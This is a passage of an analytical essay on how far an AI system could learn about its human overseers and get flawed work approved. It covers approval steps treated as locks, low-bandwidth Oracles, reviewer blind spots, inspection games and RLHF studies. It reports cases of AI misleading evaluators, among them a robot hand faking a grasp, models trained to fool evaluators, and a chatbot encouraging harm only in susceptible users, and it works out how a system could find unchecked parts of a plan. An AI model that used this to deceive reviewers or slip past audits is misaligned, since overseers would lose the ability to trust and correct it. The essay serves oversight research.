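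"Best blind" means the most entropy that a blind controller could remove from any starting distribution, including ones far more favourable than the feedback controller's. If both controllers had to start from the same distribution, the inequality can fail, because a reading may leave the feedback controller in a situation where a fixed action works unusually well.

A system can also remove entropy from a decision without getting the decision it wants. If a reviewer approves half of all plans, her verdict has one bit of entropy. A system that always sends her a blank page removes the full bit without knowing anything about her, because she will reject it every time, but it gets nothing approved. For a single verdict, Touchette and Lloyd's theorem therefore sets no useful limit, while d(q||p) does, because it counts only approvals as success. According to *Information-theoretic formulation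 of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the theorem from entropy to a broader class of costs, which brings it closer to addressing what a controller is trying to achieve.

### A small key and a large message

In 2023 John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, asked how much control one extra bit of observation could give. He treated the world as a communication channel. A system receives a random goal, written as a long string of coin flips, and acts to produce a matching outcome. The more one can learn about the goal from the outcome, the more control the system has. The channel's capacity is the most control the system can have.

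Wentworth conjectured that observing n bits about the world could raise this capacity by at most n bits. The light switch example is consistent with this conjecture. Without seeing the switch, the system can't make the outcome reflect its goal at all. With one bit of observation, it can set the switch either way, which is one bit of control.

He refuted the conjecture himself with a counterexample based on readers' suggestions. Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password will be right once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so it sends about a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who has seen the password sends a million bits. Fifty bits of observation have therefore multiplied the system's control by about 2⁵⁰, or roughly a thousand trillion. In the switch example, one bit of observation took control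 from zero to one, so multiplication isn't the general rule either.

This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, even though the theorem allows only one extra bit of control for each bit observed. Touchette and Lloyd measure how much more predictable the outcome becomes, while Wentworth measures how many different outcomes the system can bring about at will. The theorem's baseline is also high, because it is the most entropy a blind controller could remove from any starting distribution. Suppose the password guards a million random bits, which anyone who gets in can overwrite. One possible starting distribution has the same password every time, so a blind controller whose fixed guess is that password can remove a million bits of entropy without observing anything. A controller that has read a truly random password also removes a million bits, which is within the theorem's limit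 of 1,000,050.

The minimum d(q||p) agrees with both results. A blind guess succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so succeeding every time takes 50 bits, whether the lock guards one bit or a million. The bound measures how hard the lock is to open and does not measure the value of what it guards.

Some readers found the counterexample unsatisfying. One replied that the world as a whole is rarely built like a lock, since otherwise people could work magic, producing enormous effects with a short formula. Someone else answered that small pieces of knowledge sometimes do have such effects. Maxwell's equations make electronics possible, and knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, lets people produce large amounts of food and explosives. Someone then pointed out that these are facts about laws, which can be short because the world is regular,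 and that people needed many experiments to find them. A thief with a bank password also relies on knowing what banks and money are, and on a bank that somebody else has already built. Both sides accept that short keys can have large effects where the surroundings are arranged for it, but they disagree about how common such arrangements are.

### Is an approval step a lock?

An approval step resembles a lock, though this is an inference from the mathematics without experimental support. The transit reviewer's verdict carries at most one bit, but it may decide whether the city carries out, as written, a report of up to 800,000 bits. If p is 30%, about 1.15 bits of information about her could be enough to determine, nine times in ten, whether the whole report takes effect. Her approval is also a much weaker lock than a 50-bit password.

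But a reviewer differs from a password lock, which accepts any message from someone who has the key. She reads the message, and the same document serves as both key and message. If she checks the cost estimates carefully, the system can't write arbitrary ones, however well it knows her. It can freely choose only the parts of the plan that her checks don't determine, though those may still be large. If her checks fixed 95% of the report's 800,000 bits, the system could choose the remaining 40,000 freely.

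Approval may not be the last step either. Engineers might notice a flaw when they draw up the detailed designs, and a city council can stop a line halfway through construction. If other people are likely to catch the problem later, a system that gets past the reviewer gains much less than the whole plan. Getting past an approval step gives a system the most control when the overseer must accept or reject a large package as a whole, leaves most of it unchecked, and makes a final decision that is hard to reverse.

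So developers can limit the damage without hiding anything about reviewers. They can split a plan into smaller parts and have somebody approve each one, or start with a trial that the city can undo. These changes reduce how much depends on a single verdict. But they may not change p, and they give the system more verdicts to learn from.

### Limiting what the system can send

A different approach is to limit the system's output rather than its knowledge. A message of n bits can take at most 2ⁿ forms, so it can carry at most n bits of information about an overseer, even if the system knows everything about her.

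For small outputs, counting the possible messages gives a stronger result. The system can succeed only if at least one of the 2ⁿ permitted messages would work on this overseer. Each message works on at most a fraction p of overseers, so the system's success rate is at most 2ⁿ × p. Each extra bit of output doubles this limit. If p is one in a million, a system with 10 bits of output succeeds at most about once in a thousand attempts. With 20 bits, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. If p is 30%, the limit is 60% for one bit and exceeds 100% for two.

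Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose limiting the output of an Oracle, an AI that can act only by answering questions. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape human control, and at least one message it could write would lead people to release it. Their "low-bandwidth Oracle" must choose its answer from a list that people have drawn up in advance, and in the most extreme version it can answer only yes or no. For more general answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing only shorter ones.

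Their design limits both what the Oracle can write and how much. People write the list it chooses from, so it can't add an argument or a threat. A count of the bits an AI sends has to include everything the overseer reads. If an AI designs two transit plans and asks a reviewer to pick one, her answer is one bit, but the AI has already sent her two long documents.

The weak point of this approach is estimating the length of the shortest harmful message, which depends on the overseer and the situation. A one-word answer can do a lot of harm if somebody has already arranged for something important to depend on it, but the harm then comes more from the arrangement than from the word.

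Short answers can also change the facts they describe. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an Oracle rewarded for predictions that come true, and free to phrase them as it likes, may word them to be self-fulfilling. Restricting the phrasing removes only some of this freedom. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an Oracle that names the share likely to rise most over the next week. If it chooses from 1,024 companies, its answer is only 10 bits, but investors who hear it may push up that company's share price.

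In a toy model from the same paper, a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60% of whatever the Oracle predicts. A company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if the Oracle predicts 6. If the Oracle instead predicts 10.5, the company makes exactly 10.5. An Oracle rewarded for accuracy could therefore raise the company's profit by 75% without saying anything false.

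Armstrong and O'Rourke use this model to test their other design, the counterfactual Oracle. It earns a reward only in the rare cases when nobody sees its answer and an automatic system scores the answer against what happens. Influencing readers therefore earns it nothing, and it learns to predict 6. Its answers can be as long as people like, but they predict what happens if nobody reads them, so they are least accurate when reading them changes the outcome.

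People can easily exceed the low-bandwidth design's limit by asking more questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. These people might ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each Oracle can contribute half of a harmful message, and two answers that are each on a list of safe answers may be harmful together.

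A single Oracle that cares about its future rewards can do the same thing over a series of questions, so the design requires it to care only about the next answer. Otherwise, twenty yes/no answers amount to one 20-bit message, which is long enough to remove the guarantee even when the blind success rate is one in a million.

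## What could a system work out about overseers with no data on humans?

Withholding data about people may not keep a restricted system's blind success rate low, because the system might infer some of what reviewers have in common from facts it does know. If it knows what reviewing involves, it might work out some of a reviewer's weaknesses, much as AlphaZero worked out strong moves from the rules of a game. For instance, every reviewer has limited time, and one who runs out leaves something unchecked.

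### Weaknesses of any limited reviewer

Suppose the transit reviewer has 70 minutes for each plan. Checking the cost table takes 10 minutes, and 5% of plans have an error there. The ridership model takes 60 minutes, and 6% of plans have an error there. The drainage appendix takes 40 minutes, and 1% of plans have an error there. To catch as many errors as possible, she should check the cost table and the ridership model and skip the appendix.

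A committee or a computer program with the same 70 minutes should do the same, so a system could predict the blind spot without knowing what kind of reviewer it faces, provided it had the three error rates and the three checking times. A transit system may well know the error rates, since they are facts about plans. But the checking times depend on the reviewer. A program can recheck a long column of figures in a millisecond, while a person might take ten minutes and make a mistake.

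Psychologists use similar reasoning to explain why people make the mistakes they do. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from the idea that evolution and learning have given people mental shortcuts that make good use of limited time and attention. In simplified notation, the best shortcut h* for a given situation is

h* = the h that maximises E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

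Here u is the value of the decision that h leads to, the cost is the time and mental effort that h uses, and E is an average over everything that might happen. A quick, biased method can beat a slow, thorough one because a person could spend the time saved on something else.

Anchoring is one example. People's numerical estimates tend to stay too close to the first number they think of. If people adjust that number step by step, each step takes time but improves the estimate less than the one before. They do best to stop early, which leaves their estimate between the first number and the truth. Lieder and Griffiths report that many anchoring effects fit this account.

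They also describe an analysis of how many possible outcomes a person should imagine before acting, which found that the best number is very small. If acting takes at most three times as long as imagining one outcome, she should imagine only one, although higher stakes justify more. In reasoning problems, it is often better to consider only the one to three most relevant factors. A restricted system could do the mathematics behind any of these results.

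In one case, researchers used a computer to search for the best way to choose between several bets when the payoffs are hidden and looking them up takes effort. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the search produced a strategy that nobody had described before. The player looks only at what each bet pays in the most likely outcome and takes the first bet that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy specifically on the kinds of problem for which it is best.

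This is good evidence that a system can derive human habits from the effort thinking takes, but the researchers already knew a lot about people. In the second of the method's five steps, a researcher has to assume which mental operations are available and how much time and effort each one takes. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of a mind that can count and recall memories but can't apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. A computer could have the opposite limitations. In the last two steps, the researcher compares the predictions with how people behave and revises the assumptions that fail, which a restricted system can't do because it has no data on people.

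The predictions are also often wrong about particular choices. In one set of planning problems, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, but their planning matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. In some simple visual tasks, people gather more evidence than is optimal under the model, so a system that expected hasty decisions would be wrong. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

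Even so, a rough theory could shorten the system's list of candidate weaknesses. Suppose general reasoning about limited reviewers cuts the earlier list of 1,000 features to 50, while keeping the one that wins over 30% of reviewers. A random pick then succeeds 0.6% of the time instead of 0.03%. The reasoning has supplied 4.3 of the roughly 10 bits needed to identify the feature, and the system would have to get the other 5.6 from evidence about people.

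### Random checks and the inspection game

If the reviewer never opens the drainage appendix, a system that works this out can rely on the appendix going unread. A sensible reviewer will therefore check it occasionally, at random. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Suppose the overseer loses 1 when she audits and 50 when she misses a violation. An audit always reveals a violation in time to prevent harm. The system gains 1 from a violation she misses and loses 9 from one she catches. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

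| | Overseer audits | Overseer doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| **System violates** | Overseer −1, system −9 | Overseer −50, system +1 |
| **System complies** | Overseer −1, system 0 | Overseer 0, system 0 |

If the overseer never audited, the system would always violate the rules, and she would then want to audit every time. If she always audited, the system would never violate them, and the audits would be a waste. At equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, both choose at random.

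The overseer will choose at random only if she expects to lose the same amount whether or not she audits. She loses 1 if she audits. If violations occur at rate v, she loses 50v on average if she doesn't. The two are equal when v is 1/50, so violations occur 2% of the time.

Complying earns the system nothing, so it will choose at random only if violating also earns it nothing on average. If she audits at rate a, a violation earns (1 − a) − 9a on average. This is zero when a is 1/10, so she audits 10% of the time.

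Each side's rate depends only on the other side's incentives, so raising the penalty for violations doesn't reduce them. If the system loses 99 instead of 9 when she catches it, the audit rate falls to 1%, but violations still occur 2% of the time. Halving the cost of an audit does halve the violation rate, to 1%.

The calculation uses no facts about human psychology. The system can use its own gains and losses to work out how often the overseer will audit, without knowing hers. But this doesn't help it, because at the predicted audit rate of 10%, violating is worth no more to it than complying. It gains from violating only if she audits less often than that. The theory can't show that she does, because it assumes that she knows the system's incentives and responds perfectly to her own.

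An overseer does much better if she can commit to a published audit rate. Without that commitment, she loses 1 per plan on average at equilibrium, as much as if she audited everything. If she commits to auditing slightly more than 10% of plans, and the system believes her, it does best by never violating, and she loses only about 0.1 per plan. However, she must keep auditing carefully even though she never finds a violation.

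Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people who search images for a target, much as baggage screeners do, miss a far larger share of targets when targets are rare. The inspection game assumes that audits catch every violation they examine. If audits missed 30% of those violations, the equilibrium violation rate would rise from 2% to about 2.9%, and the audit rate from 10% to about 14%.

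A system could derive part of Wolfe's finding without data on people. Suppose a reviewer's suspicion of each plan can be expressed as a score, which averages 0 for sound plans and 2 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. She rejects every plan that scores above a threshold chosen to minimize the total harm from her mistakes. If half the plans are bad, and missing a bad plan is as harmful as rejecting a sound one, she misses 16% of the bad plans. If only 1% are bad, most high scores come from sound plans, so the best threshold is much higher and she misses 90% of the bad ones.

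But if only 1% of plans are bad and missing one does 50 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, a reviewer using the best threshold misses only about a quarter of the bad plans. A system could therefore predict the direction of the effect from general principles, but it would need evidence about reviewers to predict the size. The size depends on how well the reviewer can tell good plans from bad, how much she minds each kind of mistake, and perhaps how bored she gets, which the calculation leaves out.

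### Bluffing without psychology

Some game-playing programs learned without any human data, so their results show how much a system can work out from incentives alone. They did well at poker, and a simplified hand shows why the game doesn't have to depend on reading people, even though it seems to depend on it heavily.

Two players compete for a pot of $100. The first has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise, and only she knows which. She can bet another $100. The second player then either folds, which gives her the pot, or calls by matching her bet, in which case the better hand takes everything.

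If she bet only with strong hands, he would fold whenever she bet, and she would win an average of $50. She does better by also betting with half of her worthless hands, so that one bet in three is a bluff. He must then risk $100 to win $200, so he breaks even whether he calls or folds. Her average rises to $75 whatever he does. Compared with folding, calling lets her win more with her strong hands but makes her lose on her bluffs, and the two effects cancel.

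The right amount of bluffing comes from the sizes of the pot and the bet. Fear, greed and facial expressions don't affect it.

This works because the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a safe strategy of this kind, which guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. If neither player starts with an advantage, a player who uses it will at least break even on average.

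The safe strategy also passes up some profit. The first player should stop bluffing if her opponent calls every bet, and she should bet every hand if he always folds. Either way she would average $100 a hand. If the opponent is equally likely to be either type, one bit of information about him is worth $25 a hand.

A program can find safe strategies by playing against itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, describe a common method, regret matching. After each round, the program calculates how much better each action would have done than the mixture of actions it was using. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret. It then chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. In a two-player zero-sum game, its average strategy over many rounds approaches an equilibrium.

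Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professional players at six-player poker in 2019. It learned its basic strategy, including how to bluff, by playing against copies of itself, with no record of human play. The mathematical guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games and some other special cases, so it didn't apply to Pluribus. With six players, an equilibrium strategy is safe only if the other players follow the same equilibrium, and two opponents can make mistakes that hurt a third. The method still worked, probably partly because poker players compete with everyone at the table and rarely gain by cooperating.

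### Conventions that a system has to learn

Cooperation matters far more in Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres. They all give orders simultaneously each turn, and a unit can support another player's attack or defence as well as its own side's. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders to choose from.

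In their 2021 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA to play Diplomacy with no human data. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version, France against Austria. That version uses the full game's rules and map, so the vast number of possible moves evidently did not prevent this.

In the seven-player game, however, a program trained on human games did extremely badly when it played with six copies of DORA. One copy of DORA also did badly when it played with six programs trained on human games. A program that was simply weak would have struggled in both settings. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that DORA had settled on an equilibrium that didn't fit with typical human play.

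These were tests against programs that imitate people, not against people. The follow-up study put its programs in games with people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a model to imitate human players. They then trained a new program, Diplodocus, to seek high scores while paying a penalty for departing from the model's choices. Its objective was

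expected score − λ × D(π‖τ)

Here π is the program's strategy, τ is the imitation of human play, and D(π‖τ) measures how much π differs from τ. It is the same kind of average as d(q||p), but over all possible moves instead of just success and failure. The number λ sets how heavily the program is penalized for that difference.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B scores one point more. With λ at 1, the best strategy plays B about 23% of the time, because matching human play still counts for more than the extra point. With λ at 0.1, it plays B more than 99.9% of the time. During planning, Diplodocus assumed players had a range of λ values, to allow for different styles of play. It chose its own moves with a low λ, so it expected the others to play much as people do but gave more weight to points itself.

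The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, and all the players were anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. They ranked first and third by Elo rating, the system used in chess.

Diplodocus differed from DORA in several ways, so human data may not explain the whole improvement. In a closer comparison, the DORA team had started the same training procedure from an imitation of human play instead of from scratch. The resulting program did better with human-like partners, but starting with human conventions wasn't enough to keep it from drifting away from them during further self-play.

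Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example of why this happens. If two programs invent a language to win a cooperative game, it will almost certainly not be English. Their language may work as well for them as English would, but an English speaker won't understand it. More computing power doesn't lead them to English, because nothing in the rules of the game favours it.

Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and deliver soup, shows a similar problem on a small scale. Programs trained with copies of themselves work together smoothly, but do much worse with a human partner who expects them to stand somewhere else. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind developed a partial remedy, Fictitious Co-Play, that uses no human data. They trained many partners separately, so each developed its own habits, and kept half-trained versions of each to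 stand in for less skilled players. They then trained one program to cooperate with all these partners. It worked better with people than programs trained with copies of themselves, and better than one trained with an imitation of human players.

This is the best evidence here against relying on a system's ignorance of people. The program had learned to work with whatever its partner did, without learning what people do. A system might prepare for an unfamiliar reviewer in the same way, by practising on thousands of simulated reviewers with different blind spots. But a simple task in a small kitchen limits what a partner can do, so the simulated partners may have covered most of the possibilities. Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2022 that methods without human data had some success in simplified settings, but that nobody had shown them to be competitive with people in large cooperative games.

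Reviewing a transit plan is partly like poker and partly like Diplomacy. If the system is trying to hide a flaw, it and the reviewer are opponents, and incentives largely determine how often each should take a risk. But the reviewer also has to understand the plan and recognise it as the kind of document she approves, which depends on conventions. Even a system that bluffs well can't write a persuasive report in English if it has never seen English.

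Developers will have to supply some of these conventions, because they want output that people can use. A system that plans transit needs to know which units to use, what a map should look like and what a budget contains. A system that writes formal proofs for a proof-checking program needs hardly any conventions about people.

### Inference from very little evidence

If a very intelligent system could work out conventions from a few clues, those conventions would protect overseers less. Yudkowsky made a bold case for this kind of inference in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story in which humanity is in the position of an AI confined to a computer.

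In the story, people are much cleverer than they are now. Stars begin to flicker, one per second, and over a month and a half they spell out a message of about 4.2 million bits. Scientists eventually narrow its meaning down to two main theories, one of which is that the message is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second picture arrives and fits this theory but not the other. Further pictures help the scientists work out much of the physics of the senders' world.

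After thousands of years, the pictures show creatures with tentacles patiently trying to teach the word for "rock". People conclude that the senders aren't very bright, guess at how they evolved and start planning how to persuade them to let humanity out. Once the aliens explain how to reply, people learn about their psychology and talk them into providing Internet access, which takes about half an hour for the aliens.

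Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a perfect reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one more bit of evidence can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and that evidence completely uncorrelated with something provides no information about it. But he thinks these limits are far beyond anything people have achieved.

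The story doesn't show a mind working out psychology from nothing, though, because the aliens chose what to send, and their lesson about rocks revealed how clever they thought their audience was. People planned how to persuade the aliens before they could reply to them, but they learned about the aliens' psychology in detail by talking with them. Developers who withhold data on humans but then let the system talk to its reviewers would make the same mistake as the aliens.

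A computational physicist who writes as titotal took the claim about the apple literally and argued that it is false. A video of two falling apples shows them accelerating downwards, not towards each other. Apples do attract each other, but the force is billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze. A viewer could conclude that masses attract only by assuming a vast unseen mass far outside the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

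Evidence for general relativity is even harder to find. It came from telescope records of Mercury's orbit collected over centuries, and from photographs of starlight bending near the Sun during an eclipse. More footage of apples would add very little, because once a viewer knows that the apple accelerates steadily, later frames mostly repeat the earlier ones. titotal also revealed that the essay's example pictures of an apple and grass were computer-generated, by software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

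Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that the equations of general relativity might fit into less than a kilobyte, whereas an image can hold megabytes. They argue that a perfect reasoner would therefore keep such short theories under consideration, even if it didn't believe them yet. But a theory also has to explain why these particular pixels appeared, which means describing a planet, an apple and a camera. These descriptions may be much longer than the laws of physics. The defenders are more convincing about which hypotheses a system could consider, while titotal is more convincing about what it could conclude from the data, and a system has to pick out the right hypothesis to exploit a reviewer.

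Structure alone can still support impressive inferences. In 2022 somebody ran a contest based on the story, posting a file of unexplained binary data. Within two days, readers had worked out the rule that generated it. The organiser admitted the puzzle was too easy. The file used a standard human number format, which the readers knew, and it contained every step of the process rather than a few measurements of something larger. A restricted system facing an unfamiliar reviewer would have neither advantage.

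Human psychology is probably harder to infer than physics. One reader of *That Alien Message* objected that a video of a falling rock could come from humans or from many alien species, so it wouldn't reveal how humans think. Another replied that it might reveal a tiny amount, because the laws of physics limit what kinds of brain are possible. But this reader agreed that a system would need more direct evidence, such as answers to its questions, before it could manipulate anyone.

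A system might learn more from the video file than from the rock. Colour images usually store three values for each point because human eyes have three types of colour receptor. The system could guess something about human vision from this format, but not which parts of a transit plan people skip.

To test how much a system can infer about reviewers, developers could train one only on mathematics and physics, describe a reviewing task to it, and compare the errors it predicts with the errors that reviewers make. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar experiment for scientific discovery, in which an AI is given only what people knew before a breakthrough, such as physics before 1905, to see whether it could make the discovery itself. In the oversight version, the task description would have to avoid revealing facts about the reviewers. Even telling the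 system that a reviewer has an hour to check a ten-page proof reveals roughly how fast people read.

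## How much do overseers reveal by giving feedback?

A restricted system starts receiving data on people as soon as somebody judges its work. Each judgment of a transit plan, for example, depends on both the plan and the reviewer, so a system that collects enough judgments can learn about the reviewer even if its developers kept everything about psychology out of its training data.

A yes/no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and often much less about the reviewer. Suppose she judges plans correctly 90% of the time and the system already knows which of its plans are sound. The only thing it can't predict is whether she will make a mistake, so it learns at most 0.47 bits about her from each verdict, and it would learn nothing about her if she never made mistakes.

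### A thousand verdicts for eleven bits

Suppose one output in 1,000 would win approval it doesn't deserve, and the system has no idea which. If it submits outputs at random until one is approved, it will need 1,000 verdicts on average. Together these verdicts carry only about 11.4 bits of information. The one approval carries about 10 of those bits, while each rejection carries about 0.0014 because the system could have predicted it.

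Counting bits therefore makes the search look much easier than it is. A dozen well-chosen yes/no questions could supply 11.4 bits, but this system is limited by how many failures its overseer will tolerate, and it needs her to tolerate 999. If she shuts it down after 10 failures, the chance that a bad output gets through first is about 1%. The chance rises to about 10% if she allows 100 failures, and to one half if she allows 693.

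The system could search faster if it could try hundreds of tricks in one output, as the transit system did when it put half of the remaining features into each plan. That works for harmless features such as maps, but a proof with hundreds of different false steps would fail whatever the reviewer's blind spots were.

More detailed feedback also speeds up the search. A score from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits and can show that one failed attempt came closer than another. Shannon estimated that printed English holds roughly one bit per letter, so a 200-letter comment explaining a rejection might contain 200 bits and reveal which parts of the plan the reviewer read.

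A limit on failures also requires the overseer to notice them. A rejected plan with a concealed flaw may look like any other bad plan, and nobody treats a rejection during training as a warning sign, because the system learns from rejections. Developers who would investigate ten suspicious plans from a finished system may let that system fail a million times in training.

### How training can mislead without a human model

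In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, something scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of output more common. The system doesn't need to have a model of whoever gives the scores.

Suppose a system tries to prove theorems that are too hard for it, so all of its proofs are wrong. In 99% of them the error is obvious, and the reviewer approves 10% of those. In the other 1% the error is subtle, and she approves 60%. If each round of training scales the share of each kind in proportion to its approval rate, the odds of a subtle error rise sixfold per round. After four rounds, 93% of the proofs contain subtle errors, and the reviewer approves 56% of all proofs instead of about 10%, although they are all still wrong.

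Training can lead a system to make subtle errors that its overseers miss, even if it knows nothing about them, much as stick insects came to look like twigs without knowing anything about how birds see. But training can only reinforce errors that the system already makes. If subtle errors appeared in only one proof in a million, the system would have to write about a million proofs before training could reinforce the first one. A model of its overseers would save it most of that search.

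In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually compare pairs of outputs, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how this can increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. If the comparisons favour agreeable answers, the reward model learns that bias and training the system amplifies it.

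A slight bias in feedback can have a large effect. Suppose people prefer the agreeable answer in 55% of comparisons. Under the standard formula for RLHF, the agreeable answer's reward is then higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Training typically maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the original system, the same kind of objective Diplodocus used. If the original system agreed with users half the time and the penalty's weight, λ, is 0.1, the trained system agrees 88% of the time.

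*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a correction that keeps the system as close as possible to the ordinary trained one without letting it agree with users more often than it did before training. Developers can only apply this correction if they know which bias to look for. They can measure agreement, but it may never occur to them that a reviewer habitually skims line 40.

### Learning from a few hundred comparisons

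The best evidence on systems that began with almost no information about people is from 2017. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. The programs began by acting at random. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned to explain these choices, using the formula

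P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the programs did almost as well on eight robotics tasks as they did with the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were mixed. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. Those comparisons carried at most 900 bits of information, and presumably most of it was about what a good backflip looks like rather than about the person watching.

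The programs had no human writing or recordings to learn from. Their information about people came from the comparisons and from the researchers' assumptions about how people choose. Simulations often end an episode when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad. The researchers removed this easily overlooked clue by replacing these endings with a penalty that the program had to discover.

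One of the programs still learned to fool its evaluators. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

This is one anecdote and doesn't show how often such things happen, but it does show that a system can learn to mislead people without having read anything about them. The program probably had no concept of a person either. Hand positions that looked right from one camera got approval, and training made them more common. The trick worked because a flat picture hides depth, and it would have fooled almost any viewer.

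The reward model also meant that a program could fail many thousands of times without anyone seeing it, because people judged less than 1% of what the programs did and the reward model scored the rest. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

However, a trick that fools the reward model may not fool people. When the researchers collected feedback only at the start of training, a program that played Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies that anyone watching could see were a problem. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helps to correct mistakes like this, but not if the people giving feedback make the same mistake, as the robot hand showed.

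### Language models that already know about people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such training on human evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and didn't tell the evaluators whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

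One question-answering model was trained on a reward learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and another on a reward learned from people's general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
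|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more correct. With the first reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used their full three minutes on the questions and slightly more time than before on the programs, so they hadn't become careless. Most evaluators made more errors after the training, including nine in ten for the programs, so the results weren't due to a few gullible people.

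The models knew nothing about the particular evaluator who would judge them. Training had instead raised the blind success rate.

Neither model lacked information about people, though. The first started as Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a huge amount of human writing, and the researchers had already taught it to imitate arguments. The second started as DeepSeek-Coder, another pretrained language model, which they had taught to imitate correct programs. The experiments show that training on approval can make a model more misleading, but they didn't test a system whose information about people was restricted.

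The programming experiment comes closer, because its training reward didn't include any human verdicts. In a pilot study, the researchers found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept them simple. They built this habit into the reward, which then predicted the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as one evaluator's verdicts predicted another's. After training, wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests. Through the design of the reward, the researchers had introduced a single fact about evaluators, one that takes few bits to state to anyone who knows what a test is.

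Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier probe had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than chance on the models trained with RLHF. Perhaps those models contained no distinct signal of deceptive intent, as would be expected if training had selected for misleading behavior that the models didn't plan, but one failed method is weak evidence for that.

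### Targeting a small minority

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a model can tell its overseers apart. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. These users asked for help with a booking, discussed politics, wondered whether to do something harmful, or talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist.

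In the therapy conversations, the researchers made only some users susceptible. These users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging a harmful desire. The chatbot could read a short description of each user, which hinted at whether the person was independent or easily led. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in that group and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

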